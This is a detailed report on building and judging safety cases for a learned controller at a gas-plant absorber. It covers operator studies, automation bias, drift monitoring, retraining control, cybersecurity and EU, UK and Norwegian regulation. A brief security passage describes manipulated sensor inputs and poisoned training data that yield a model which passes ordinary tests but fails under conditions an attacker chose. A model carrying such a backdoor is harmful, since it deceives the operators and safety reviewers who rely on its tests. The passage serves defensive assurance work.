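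The table compares the group that had AI advice with the group that had everything else:

| Measure | Pressure control fault | Nitrogen supply fault | Cooling fault with alarm flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reaction | Faster | Faster | No significant difference |
| Recovery | Faster | Faster | Not measured |
| Severity of the outcome | No significant difference | Better | No significant difference |
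| Error rate | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The AI advice saved time in the two simpler cases, which is valuable when operators have only a few minutes to respond. Amazu and colleagues also report better "overall performance" in those cases, but they calculated that score from recovery time, so it is not separate evidence. In the alarm flood, where help would matter most, they found no significant improvement in outcomes or errors.

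The advice may still have helped in the flood, despite the lack of a significant difference. Each of these two groups had only 21 people, and an experiment of that size would miss a fall in the error rate from 50 to 25 per cent more often than not. Amazu and colleagues report p-values but not effect sizes.

Alarm prioritisation, which requires no machine learning, did reduce errors significantly in the flood. The evidence is modest, because the researchers made about 30 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would normally look significant by chance. However, the result fits the queue calculation, since prioritisation helps people reach the important alarm sooner.

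### Faster responses and lower awareness

Several other papers analyse the same experiment, so they add detail but do not replicate it. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared 47 participants with and without AI advice. Those with advice responded faster, followed the prescribed control values more accurately and reported a lower workload, but the plant recovered about equally well in both groups.

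The group with advice also had lower situation awareness, according to the questionnaires. Eye tracking during the critical alarms showed that its members focused more on the AI's suggestions than on the procedures. However, the paper's abstract reports an increase in awareness, while its results and discussion report a decrease. The paper also contradicts itself on which group performed better overall. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, likewise found better performance and less mental effort, but warned that awareness may decrease as operators come to depend on the advice.

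Physical measurements support the finding of lower effort. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 21 participants with AI advice had pupils 5 to 9 per cent smaller than the 20 without it, after adjustment for differences before the alarm. Smaller pupils can indicate less mental effort. Pulse, temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly between the groups. Lower effort could mean that the advice made the task easier or that people were thinking less about the plant, and the difference matters when an operator has to take over.

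An experiment with deliberately wrong advice would help separate these explanations. Abbas and colleagues treated the program's suggestions as optimal, so following them closely counted as good performance. Their comparison therefore provides no evidence about whether operators would have rejected bad advice.

Suppose operators at the absorber mishandle 10 per cent of events without advice and 5 per cent with correct advice, but follow wrong advice 80 per cent of the time and handle the event correctly otherwise. If the advice is wrong in a fraction w of events, the share they mishandle is

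0.05(1 − w) + 0.8w

This exceeds 10 per cent once w is above about 0.067, or one event in 15. Advice that is right nine times out of 10 would therefore make the operators perform worse. Engineers could measure both error rates on a simulator by including some bad advice without telling the participants which advice is bad.

Evidence from nuclear power is also encouraging. Abbas and colleagues describe an experiment in which 32 graduate students identified the correct procedure for abnormal events. A support system reduced their errors and decision time by 25 per cent each, increased the accuracy of their decisions by 18 per cent and reduced their mental workload. These gains are substantial, but the participants were again students in a short experiment, not experienced operators who had worked with the same system for years.

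### Over-trust, under-use and fading skill

Markussen and colleagues write that when automation takes over routine decisions, people may assume that everything is fine, accept the system's output because it is usually right, or become less alert. If the automation then fails, operators have to work out the state of the plant while trying to regain control. The more reliable a system has been, the less likely the operator is to take over in a critical situation.

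Much of the classic research on these effects used simulated flying tasks, and driving studies have examined how people take over from automated cars. The basic limits on attention probably apply in a control room, but the measured times and error rates may not. A driver may have seconds to respond to a visible hazard, while a plant operator may have 20 minutes but has to infer the danger from dozens of readings. The formaldehyde experiment is closer to the work of operating the absorber, but each scenario lasted at most 18 minutes, so it could not measure boredom over a long shift or loss of skill over several years.

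People can also trust a system too little and switch it off or ignore its correct warnings, especially after many false alarms. Grant, in *Offshore energy industry urged to prioritise safety in the era of AI*, recalls that 2023 DNV research found a lack of trust in AI in the offshore sector. By 2025, 60 per cent of respondents to a DNV survey of 1,160 companies planned to use AI-driven applications in their operations within a year, up from 47 per cent in 2024. Wider use does not necessarily mean people know when to trust AI.

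Loss of manual skill is a particular concern where a learned controller replaces frequent manual work. At Yokkaichi, operators adjusted the valves every 10 to 15 minutes, which gave them about 100 to 140 chances to practise each day. If a learned controller needed a manual takeover once a year and five operators took turns at the panel, each would take over about once in five years, too seldom to keep up a difficult skill. Staff who joined after the controller was installed might never have run the unit by hand.

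DNV presented another paper on interactions between people and AI at the Offshore Europe conference in September 2025. It is very probably F. Brierton's *The Unseen Risks of AI in the Offshore Energy Sector*, listed in the contents of the Society of Petroleum Engineers' *SPE Offshore Europe Conference and Exhibition 2025* (2025). According to Grant, the paper identifies unpredictable interactions between people and AI as the greatest threat to operational safety, because they are harder to detect than cyberattacks or equipment failures. Grant's article gives no data to support that ranking.

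In the article, Graham Faiz, DNV's head of digital energy, gives a useful example of an engineer who uses generative AI to write operating procedures for new equipment. If the procedure for the absorber's low-level alarm were wrong, training would teach every operator to carry out the wrong response faster. DNV proposes a safety framework that covers the AI's whole life cycle and its effects on people and the wider system, and plans to develop it by studying specific offshore uses.

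*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023), a literature review, describes the research on this subject as fragmented and inconsistent. An assessor should therefore give more weight to exercises with the plant's own operators and displays than to general claims that people work well, or badly, with AI.

### Do the proposed remedies work?

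#### Explanations

Markussen and colleagues distinguish explanations of how a system reaches its decisions from displays of what it is doing now and plans to do next. At the absorber, an explanation might be "the valve opened because gas flow increased", while a display of its plans might read "the level will fall to 14 cubic metres in ten minutes". The operator can check the second against the real level.

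The evidence that explanations help is limited. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand also had better situation awareness, but this may be because people who understood the plant better found the explanations easier to follow. Explanations also take time to read. For urgent situations, Markussen and colleagues recommend showing only a few essential readings and a brief suggested action. They warn that fluent text from a language model can make people more likely to agree with a bad plan.

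#### Uncertainty displays

Markussen and colleagues also want systems to warn operators when faults or increased uncertainty may make the displayed information wrong. Such warnings could speed up diagnosis, but a confidence score from the learned controller is not an independent alarm. Engineers should test the display with both correct and incorrect outputs, and measure whether it helps operators reject more incorrect outputs without rejecting too many correct ones.

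Another approach is to predict when the operator is likely to fail. Abbas and colleagues did this using plant readings, alarms and participants' actions, and report 95.8 per cent accuracy in the alarm-flood scenario. Such a program could alert a supervisor early enough to help. But the result comes from one fault on one simulator, and a company using the program in a real control room would need to decide who may see the predictions about its staff.

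#### Involvement and manual practice

Keeping operators involved in decisions is a common way to counter their loss of awareness. An operator can't practically approve every move of a controller that acts every 10 seconds, but could be asked to approve only unusual moves, such as lowering the absorber's target level by more than 2 cubic metres. Even then, Markussen and colleagues warn that operators can become "button pushers" who accept whatever the system proposes. The plant can check for this by recording how often operators reject proposals and how long they take to decide.

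Regular manual operation addresses the loss of skill more directly. Each operator at the absorber might run the drain valve by hand for one shift a month and practise emergencies on a simulator. The manual shifts would reduce the controller's efficiency gains, and operators could make mistakes during them. But the shifts would also reveal any operators who can no longer control the unit, and it is better to find this out on a quiet day than after the learned controller has failed.

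#### Better displays and automatic trips

Simpler changes to the control room may also help. In the formaldehyde experiment, putting procedures on screen shortened the response to the simplest fault but made little difference to the other faults. Preference is a poor guide to performance here, because Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues found in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* that participants with prioritised alarms and paper procedures rated their procedural support slightly higher than the other groups did.

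Automatic trips avoid most of the limits on human response. Even the weakest SIL 1 function reduces risk by a factor of at least 10, the most that the plant can usually claim for an operator's response. If the correct response to an alarm is always to close the same valve, there is little reason to make an operator do it within two minutes. Markussen and colleagues recommend that the industry explore more automatic activation of independent barriers.

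Automation can also free operators for the decisions that still need them. Abbas and colleagues describe a system for responding to nuclear emergencies that cut the number of operator tasks by 95 per cent in scenario tests. It used fixed rules and covered only the early stage of an emergency. A rule can similarly handle low level at the absorber, but a person may still have to judge whether an unusual combination of flow and temperature means foaming solvent, a bad sensor or a controller mistake. The plant should allow more time for that judgement than for a practised response to a clear alarm, and claim less credit for it in the safety case.

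## Monitoring, retraining and control of changes

The evidence in a safety case comes from one version of a controller on one plant, and both can change after approval. *Alignment monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) notes that the guarantees of formal verification hold only while the model of the system matches reality, and proposes scoring how well the model predicts what the system does next. At the absorber, a program could run the approved simulator alongside the plant, predict the level ten minutes ahead and record the error. If the error grows, tests on that simulator become weaker evidence about the real vessel.

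### What can change and what would reveal it

DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists worn sensors, new operating conditions and flawed updates among the reasons an AI system can get worse in service. It helps to sort such changes by where they occur, because different people have to act on them. (All figures for the absorber are illustrative.)

| Where | Change | Signal | Delay | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
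| Plant | Deposits narrow the drain valve | Valve opening at normal solvent flow | About three months | Maintenance staff |
| Plant | Feed gas contains more hydrogen sulphide | Analysis of the incoming gas | Minutes with an online analyser, a week with weekly samples | Process engineer, ideally before the gas arrives |
| Plant | New level sensor reads 1 cubic metre high | Difference from the SIS sensor | Under an hour | Instrument technician |
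| Plant | Smaller relief valve on the drum | None | No limit | Engineer who proposes the replacement |
| Data path | Level readings arrive two minutes late | Age of each reading | Seconds | Automatic handover, then the control engineer |
| Model | Somebody installs the wrong version | Checksum of the installed file | None, if the check runs before start-up | Control engineer |
| Model | The approved version handles some conditions badly | Clamp activity, alarms, SIS demands | Weeks to more than a year | Process safety engineer |

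Good control can hide a fault in the plant. Suppose deposits take away 2 per cent of the drain valve's original capacity each month. The controller compensates by opening the valve wider, so the level stays steady and no alarm sounds. The opening at normal flow rises from 43 to about 46 per cent in three months, which a trend chart would show. After about 14 months the valve has to be 60 per cent open, the clamp's limit, to match the inflow. With any more fouling, the absorber starts to fill.

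The smaller relief valve is harder to detect because it changes none of the controller's inputs, but it makes the same control valve position less safe than before. ISO/IEC calls a change in the relationship between inputs and correct outputs concept drift, and gives the example of a machine that runs faster and so needs a larger safety distance. No monitor on the absorber's controller would detect the new relief valve, so the plant has to rely on its paperwork to identify the change.

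Delayed readings look normal while the level is steady. If the solvent pump stops when readings are arriving two minutes late, the absorber loses 6 cubic metres before the controller receives any sign of it. Checking the age of the readings works only if the sensor adds the timestamp, because a timestamp added on arrival does not show the delay.

A model that performs badly can take the longest to detect. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) points out that the labelled examples needed to detect drift are often scarce in industry. At the absorber, the clearest label is a demand on the SIS, and the hazard analysis gives an expected rate of only 0.145 a year from the learned controller. If that rate rose tenfold, the first demand would come after eight months on average and the second after 17. Smaller, more frequent events give an earlier warning. If the clamp normally limits 20 of the policy's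 commands a month, 40 in one month is very unlikely to be chance.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, recommends logging the inputs and outputs of AI components under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish the AI's actions from an operator's. It also recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The absorber, for example, might switch to its conventional controller if the ten-minute prediction stays off by more than 1 cubic metre for half an hour.

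The monitors also need testing. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which many practical methods for detecting changes in data failed without any obvious sign. Engineers could add an error of 1 cubic metre to recorded level readings and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

### An architecture for monitoring and updating

Niclas Flehmig, a doctoral researcher at NTNU, proposed an architecture for these tasks in the presentation by Myklebust and colleagues. It extends the TR 5469 design, in which one supervisory component monitors the AI's outputs and can restrict them or switch to a backup. Flehmig gives monitoring its own component, adds another for updating the model, and wants a person as supervisor:

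| Component | Task | Example at the absorber |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Checks inputs and outputs for outliers and concept drift, measures performance and calculates an index of degradation | Reports that the drain valve has opened wider every month |
| Human supervisor | Receives the reports and controls updating | Inspects the valve before considering retraining |
| Updating | Works offline and supplies a retrained, reverified replacement | Trains a candidate while the approved version keeps running |

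The supervisor matters here because retraining would be the wrong response to a fouled valve. A retrained policy would adapt to the deposits, which could then go undetected for longer.

Flehmig's 2024 slides report no evaluation of the architecture. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, later developed the monitoring part for AI agents. A detector flags unfamiliar inputs, and a second layer tries to show how the AI is handling them. A person then decides whether to let the AI continue, interrupt it or switch to a fallback. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also lacks extensive empirical validation. Their analysis assumes perfect testing before deployment and leaves out hardware faults and attacks.

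Flehmig and colleagues expect false alarms, warn that the explanations can mislead, and say the method does not suit real-time decisions. An engineer can take a week to decide whether to retrain the absorber's controller, but if the drain valve opens fully, the operator has about two minutes between the alarm and the trip. The plant therefore still needs its automatic fallback. NTNU says its research has to answer several questions, including how a conventional controller might take over from a drifting AI.

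### Why learning during operation undermines the evidence

A policy that keeps learning in service soon differs from the one engineers tested. If the absorber's policy updates itself every night, no version runs for more than 24 hours. By the earlier formula, a failure-free day rules out only rates above about 1,100 dangerous failures a year. Even if each version is nearly identical to the last, small changes add up, and the team would need evidence that they stay harmless.

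Continued learning can also weaken a policy's response to rare events. ISO/IEC warns that continued learning may overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. Suppose the original training set contains 100,000 minutes, including 2,000 minutes of simulated pump trips. A year of operation adds about 525,600 minutes, nearly all of them uneventful. Pump trips then fall from 2 per cent of the data to about 0.3 per cent. If training weights every minute equally, they have about a sixth of their former influence.

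As in shadow mode, the new records cover only the conditions that the running controller produces. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* warns that systems which influence their own training data can amplify their biases.

CISA advises operators to "continuously update and refine AI models with new OT data", where OT means operational technology such as plant control systems. Followed literally, this would conflict with a safety case that covers a fixed version of the model. But CISA also wants operators to validate models in simulation before deployment, so the advice is workable if the plant collects data continuously, retrains offline and approves each new version separately. The car industry has a firmer rule in ISO/PAS 8800, which, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), requires re-approval of any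 modified AI system before it returns to operation.

### Management of change for a model

Plants use a formal review called management of change before they alter equipment or procedures. Koelemij argues that this review should also cover models and their data sources. A model's version number should identify everything that affects its behaviour, including the trained parameters, training data, reward, simulator, input scaling and output limits. Two controllers with identical parameters behave differently if one receives the level in cubic metres and the other in per cent.

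*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) lists the usual triggers for retraining: a schedule, falling performance, a drift alarm, a change in the data supply or a manual decision. The hazard analysis needs separate triggers, because some changes affect safety even when nobody retrains anything. For the absorber, they might be:

| Change | Hazard analysis | Tests |
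|---|---|---|
| Retraining on newer data only | Check that the assumed failure rate still holds | All regression tests, then shadow mode |
| New input or reward | Reopen the study of sensor faults or reward terms | The same, plus fault injection |
| Wider valve limits or control of another valve | Reopen the HAZOP and LOPA | The same, plus a new period of limited control |
| New feed gas, solvent or equipment | Reopen the affected nodes | Simulation of the new conditions, even if the model is unchanged |
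| Identical replacement sensor | Leave closed if the readings agree | Comparison with the SIS sensor |

ISO/IEC recommends planning for foreseeable changes during development, for example with a model change protocol that sets out how to handle each one. Similar advice comes from outside the process industry. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) would allow a return to earlier stages of assurance in response to findings in service. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines a case for a general-purpose AI model, notes that aviation, rail and nuclear energy maintain their safety cases throughout a system's life. The paper lists new information about threats as one reason for reassessment.

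Regression tests repeat earlier tests on the new version to find anything that has become worse. They should cover the whole policy, even if the team changed only its training data for foaming solvent. In conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects, but ISO/IEC warns that training data added to reduce one risk can disturb how a model handles others.

A failed update might combine new parameters with old input scaling. The conventional controller should therefore run the absorber during installation, and the new version should reproduce a stored set of outputs before it takes over.

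Rollback restores the previous version of the policy, which may no longer suit the plant. If the team retrained the policy because a new sensor reads differently, the old version would respond incorrectly to its readings. The plant should therefore fall back to the conventional controller first, while engineers check whether the old version is still valid.

### A retrained controller that is better on average

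Suppose the absorber runs version 14 of its policy, and the developer proposes version 15 after adding a year of plant data. At low gas flow, the plant also circulates less solvent, about 1 cubic metre a minute instead of 3. The drain valve then sits at 14 per cent open, and an error of a few percentage points changes the outflow by a much larger fraction. The new data contain little low-flow operation. The developer measures how far the level strays from its target:

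| Operation | Share of time | Average error, version 14 | Average error, version 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal flow | 95% | 0.50 cubic metres | 0.35 cubic metres |
| Low flow | 5% | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| All operation | 100% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

Version 15 is about 12 per cent more accurate overall, but its error at low flow has tripled. The effect on safety could be larger than the 5 per cent share of time suggests. Suppose 30 per cent of pump trips happen at low flow, because the plant passes through it during startup and shutdown. Version 14 drains the absorber to the SIS trip in 2 per cent of pump trips at either flow. Version 15 does so in 1 per cent at normal flow and 15 per cent at low flow. The overall share rises from 2 per cent to

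0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.052

With one pump trip every ten years, this cause now contributes 0.0052 dangerous failures a year instead of 0.002.

The result of the review depends on which tests the plant requires:

| Test | Would it catch the problem? |
|---|---|
| Average error over all records | No, it shows an improvement |
| Average error at each gas flow | Yes |
| 20 varied pump trips at low flow | Very probably, since version 15 would get through all 20 only 4% of the time |
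| Two weeks in shadow mode | Probably not |
| Detector for unfamiliar inputs | No, because low flow is familiar |

Shadow mode would probably miss the problem. If low flow occurs in two nine-day periods a year, a two-week trial at a random time has about a 13 per cent chance of including any of it. Even if the trial did include low flow, the existing controller would keep the level steady, and the pump might not trip.

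The acceptance rule should compare the two versions in every dangerous situation from the hazard analysis, and an improvement in one situation should not offset a decline in another. ISO/IEC cautions that summary metrics can hide safety problems in this way.

The plant's process safety engineer, who is responsible for the hazard analysis, should refuse to approve version 15 for all conditions. The engineer should be independent of the retraining project, whose members may be judged on accuracy or energy savings. A production manager should not be able to overrule the refusal without a new safety review. A language model could help compare test results, but CISA says such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

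The plant could keep version 14 or allow version 15 only at normal flow, with the conventional controller taking over below a set flow. The second option adds handovers just as the plant enters a difficult condition, so engineers would have to test the handovers too. The developer could also retrain with more weight on low-flow records. ISO/IEC suggests representing rare events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. The retrained controller, version 16, would need the full set of regression tests because the new weighting might have made something else worse.

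### Security where the safety case depends on it

#### Manipulated inputs

Tests with random sensor noise provide little evidence of how a model will respond to deliberate manipulation, because an attacker can search for the small changes that mislead the model most. ISO/IEC notes that such changes can be hard to spot in numerical data as well as in images. Comparing the control sensor with the SIS sensor could reveal the manipulation if the attacker cannot alter both signals.

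Attackers can also tamper with training data. ISO/IEC warns that a poisoned model may behave correctly on ordinary tests and fail only under conditions the attacker chose. The plant therefore needs to control who can change the data and record where it came from, in addition to running regression tests.

#### Remote updates

If a supplier can replace the model remotely without the plant's approval, the safety case may describe a version that is no longer running. A digital signature shows who issued an update but not whether it is safe at this absorber. The plant should install each version itself, after its own review. CISA advises operators to keep control over which AI features are active and to ask whether a product can work without a continuous connection to the supplier. It also wants suppliers to disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.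 Such a disclosure should trigger a review of the hazard analysis.

#### Cloud links

CISA prefers systems that push data out without giving outsiders permanent access to the plant. This suits a remote monitor, which only receives readings. A controller in the cloud also sends commands back, so the plant must protect that return path and allow for its delays.

A shared server can undo the separation between control and safety. In the earlier event tree, the learned controller causes 0.145 demands a year and the SIF fails on one in 200 of them, so about 0.0007 times a year the relief valve is the only automatic protection left. Suppose a monitoring server can write to both systems, and once in 1,000 years a fault or intruder on that server drains the absorber and disables the SIF. That adds 0.001 such events a year, which more than doubles the total. The monitor needs readings from the SIS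 but doesn't need to send anything back, so a one-way link is enough. Before start-up, engineers should try to change a trip setting from the monitoring server and confirm that they cannot.

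## Writing the safety case and having it judged

The people a safety case has to convince vary by country. In some countries, a plant may not run until the regulator has accepted its safety case, while in others the regulator never receives one. The rules below barely mention machine learning, so a team usually has to work out how general duties apply to its controller.

### Who decides

| Place | What the operator prepares | Who judges it |
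|---|---|---|
| UK, offshore | Safety case | The regulator, which must accept it before operation |
| UK, largest onshore sites | Safety report | The regulator, which examines it and can prohibit operation |
| Australia, offshore | Safety case | The offshore safety regulator NOPSEMA, which must accept it |
| Australia, largest onshore sites | Safety case | The state or territory regulator, when it licenses the site |
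| Norway | Analyses and documents that show compliance | Mainly the company, with audits by Havtil |
| US, onshore process plants | Process hazard analysis and related records | Mainly the company, with government inspections |
| US, LNG export terminals | Application and hazard studies | FERC before construction, with federal pipeline safety rules for operation |

In the UK, the regulator must accept a revised safety case before an operator makes a material change to an offshore installation. The regulations do not mention learned controllers, so the operator has to judge whether adding one is a material change. If the controller counts as a safety-critical element, an independent verifier must examine it. The contrast Barrell drew with onshore sites in 1992 has narrowed. Since 1999, operators of the largest onshore sites have also had to demonstrate in their safety reports that they have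 taken the necessary measures.

US process safety rules require companies to analyze hazards, revalidate the analysis at least every five years, and have a written procedure for managing changes. The procedure does not have to cover a "replacement in kind", but replacing a PID loop with a trained policy would be hard to describe that way. These records would contain much of the material for a safety case, but no general rule requires the company to combine them into one argument, so a gap between two documents can go unnoticed.

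### How Norway applies its rules to AI

Norway sets the required level of safety and lets companies choose how to reach it. In May 2025, Havtil's *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), a letter to operators, rig owners and onshore plants, explained how the existing regulations apply to AI. Several of its points would change what a team does at the absorber:

- **Uncertainty.** A company that knows too little about a solution's effects must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. If model predictive control would save nearly as much steam as a neural network, this rule favours the controller that engineers can read.
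- **Documentation.** The company must be able to show the authorities how developers trained, tested and validated the system, even if it bought the system from a supplier.
- **Independence.** Shutdown, process safety and gas detection systems must work independently of other systems, with or without AI.
- **Testing.** The criteria must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation.
- **Maintenance.** The maintenance programme must cover the model and its data.

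Havtil also wants companies to apply the precautionary principle, because little is known about how AI might contribute to accidents. Worker representatives must be able to take part when a new system affects safety, so the absorber's operators would have a say before the controller is installed.

DNV's *Understanding the safety impact of AI in offshore industries*, a summary of its work for Havtil, concludes that Norway's regulations are sufficient if companies apply them correctly. That is a demanding condition, because Havtil often meets decision makers in its audits who know little about how the rules cover AI, and it has found that companies tend to manage the risk of each AI system separately, without considering how several will work together. Torleif Husebø, who leads Havtil's work on process integrity, argues in Havtil's *AI requires a holistic perspective* that the regulations work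 well but the standards need more work. This seems right, because a requirement that a barrier be reliable does not specify how to measure the reliability of a trained policy. Carlsen says in *Digital Technology* that Havtil could add more detailed norms to the guidance that accompanies its regulations.

### The EU AI Act and optimising controllers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. A learned component at a gas plant can fall into this group either as a safety component in the supply of gas or as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, that an outside body must assess. The supplier's duties then include risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and cybersecurity. Suppliers of components in the gas supply category assess their own compliance, so the Act does not provide an independent judgement of the safety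 case.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for performance optimisation, automation or similar purposes does not qualify unless its failure "would endanger health and safety", so a supplier cannot avoid the rules just by calling its product an optimiser.

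In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out how it would apply the gas supply category. A system counts only if its user is an organisation that an EU country has officially identified as critical. The listed activities include LNG systems, gas production and gas treatment, but not oil production or refining. The draft gives no rule for a platform that produces both oil and gas.

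Suppose a critical operator installs the learned controller on the absorber to save steam. The draft supports leaving the controller out of the high-risk group, because that group excludes optimisers that do not directly protect the plant. The draft also tells readers to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, and the SIS is there to do that.

There are also good reasons to class the controller as high-risk. It can start the accident that the SIS has to stop, and the Commission classes AI that adjusts traffic lights to traffic flow as high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas gives a closer example, though for the product route: AI that optimises combustion in household gas appliances, where a failure could produce carbon monoxide. The absorber's controller is probably not high-risk on account of gas blow-by if the SIS is fast enough and fully independent, but it probably is high-risk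 if a failure could let hydrogen sulphide through with no separate analyser to detect it. The draft does not settle either case, and it would not bind a court.

A learned detector that can only add trips might face stricter rules than the controller because its purpose is to prevent harm. The draft includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, even though it is only an additional safeguard. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page excludes a gas pipeline maintenance tool because the existing safety systems still work independently of it. A valve monitor would be harder to exclude once a plant used it to justify less frequent proof tests, since under the draft, detecting the need for essential maintenance can be a safety function.

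#### Dates and transitional rules

The EU AI Act's duties for gas supply apply from 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The gas supply duties were previously due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendments to the Act also reduced how many of its duties apply to machinery.

A gas supply system in use before December 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly (McCann FitzGerald, *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, 2026), but systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the absorber's policy would count as a significant change. The exemption could give a plant a reason to keep an old version with a known fault.

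Suppliers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Buyers should read the supplier's conditions of use as well. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can become its legal provider. The original supplier must then share information about known limitations and failures, but the amended Act removes this duty if the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use. A plant operator could then be responsible for a model without having the documents needed to defend it.

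### Joint industry guidelines

DNV is trying to fill part of the gap with a joint industry project called the Artificial Intelligence Industrial Collaborating Environment (AIICE). DNV's slides, *Responsible use of AI i the petroleum industry* (2024), describe the plan. Companies contribute real uses of AI, the project selects some of them, and specialists work out good practice for each under the relevant rules. Separate advice for an advisory drilling model and an absorber controller would be more useful than one general list of principles, but the slides contain no finished guidance.

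DNV-RP-0671 is one of the recommended practices for AI that DNV launched in 2023. World Pipelines' *DNV launches new recommended practices for safe application of industrial AI* (2023) reports that these practices use modular claims, so that each company can vouch for its own part of a system. At the absorber, the supplier could vouch for the policy's training and the plant for the SIS, but somebody must still be responsible for the connections between the modules. If the supplier assumes that the drain valve closes in 20 seconds and the plant knows that it takes 100, both modules may look sound even though the combined argument is false.

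*Vision-AI guidelines for HSSE applications* (2026), from the oil and gas producers' association IOGP, cover AI that interprets images for safety and security, but a process controller needs different evidence.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the SIS closes the shutdown valve before the absorber loses its liquid seal". Evidence might be a test in which the valve closed in 15 seconds. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. The absorber can lose at most 7 cubic metres a minute, so at most 1.75 of the 3 cubic metres left at the trip point would drain in 15 seconds. (All figures for the absorber are again illustrative.) Without the argument, a reader could not tell whether 15 seconds is fast enough.

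Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, turns such reasoning into a diagram. Rectangles contain claims, which GSN calls goals. Parallelograms contain strategies, the reasons for splitting a goal into smaller ones, and circles at the bottom refer to evidence. Boxes with rounded ends give the context, and ovals give assumptions and justifications. A small diamond under a goal means it still needs support. The diagram helps a reviewer quickly see which claims depend on a single test, but it does not make an argument valid.

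The team writing the safety case needs to include people who know the model and people who know how the plant can explode, so a supplier's developer should not write it alone. Havtil has found that developers from other industries often have limited knowledge of barriers and major accident risk, and that companies do not always involve their own safety experts enough.

### The six stages of AMLAS

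The University of York also developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for the part of a safety case that covers a machine learning component. Each stage produces evidence and a section of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage if it finds a problem.

| Stage | What the team would do for the absorber |
|---|---|
| Scoping | State the policy's authority and its share of the risk, such as one dangerous failure a year |
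| Safety requirements | Turn that share into testable rules, such as "never open the valve further below 12 cubic metres" |
| Data | Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, including pump trips and foam |
| Learning | Justify the type of model, the reward and the training settings |
| Verification | Test the requirements on cases that the developers did not use |
| Deployment | Test the policy with the real control system, clamps and fallback, and plan how to monitor it |

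The second stage is usually the hardest to defend. A policy could satisfy every rule and still drain the absorber in a way nobody thought to prohibit. The team therefore has to explain why satisfying the rules ensures "at most one dangerous failure a year", and it may not be able to do so for a complex policy.

York wrote AMLAS for supervised learning, which trains a model on examples with correct answers. Reinforcement learning trains a policy using a simulator and a reward instead, so the data stage of AMLAS would have to cover both. In 2025, researchers proposed an adaptation, AMLAS-RL, and demonstrated it on a wheeled vehicle, which is very different from a gas plant.

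AMLAS also starts from a hazard analysis that somebody else has done. An AMLAS argument cannot show that the relief valve is large enough, so the team needs to make it part of a wider safety argument.

### A fragment for the absorber

The wider argument could begin like this:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | Failures of the learned controller burst the drum no more than 0.00001 times a year |
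| Context | Version 14 at this absorber, with the drain valve limited to 54 per cent open. The conventional controller handles startup and shutdown. |
| Strategy | Multiply the rate of dangerous controller failures by the chance that each safeguard fails |
| Protection goal | Whatever the controller does, the SIF fails on no more than one demand in 200 and the relief valve on no more than one in 100 |
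| Demand goal | The controller fails dangerously no more than once a year, with no more than 0.05 of those failures a year due to its level sensor |
| Operator goal | Operators stop at least nine in ten of the other failures before the SIS has to act |

With the figures from the hazard analysis, the SIS has to act 0.145 times a year and the drum bursts about 0.000007 times a year, which narrowly meets the target. The 54 per cent limit on the drain valve comes from the earlier estimate of operators' response times.

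The evidence under each goal would include:

| Goal | Evidence | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Yearly proof tests, timed valve closures, audits of the relief valve's isolation valves, failed attempts to change SIS settings from the controller's network | Separate tests of each device can miss a shared cause of failure |
| Demand | AMLAS argument, fault injection, varied pump trips in the simulator, three years of operation without a dangerous failure | The three years of operation do not exist on the first day |
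| Operator | 29 unannounced exercises without a failure, alarm response records, a test of the override with the controller's computer switched off | Staff may perform better in an exercise than on a quiet night shift |

The demand goal requires the controller's operating record before the plant can justify operating the controller. A separate case for a first trial could avoid this circularity. Suppose engineers fit a mechanical stop that keeps the drain valve from opening beyond 42 per cent, leave the pump under its existing control and run the policy only at normal solvent flow. The policy then cannot drain the absorber while the pump is running. If the pump trips once in ten years and neither the policy nor the operator reacts, the drum bursts 0.000005 times a year, which is within the target.

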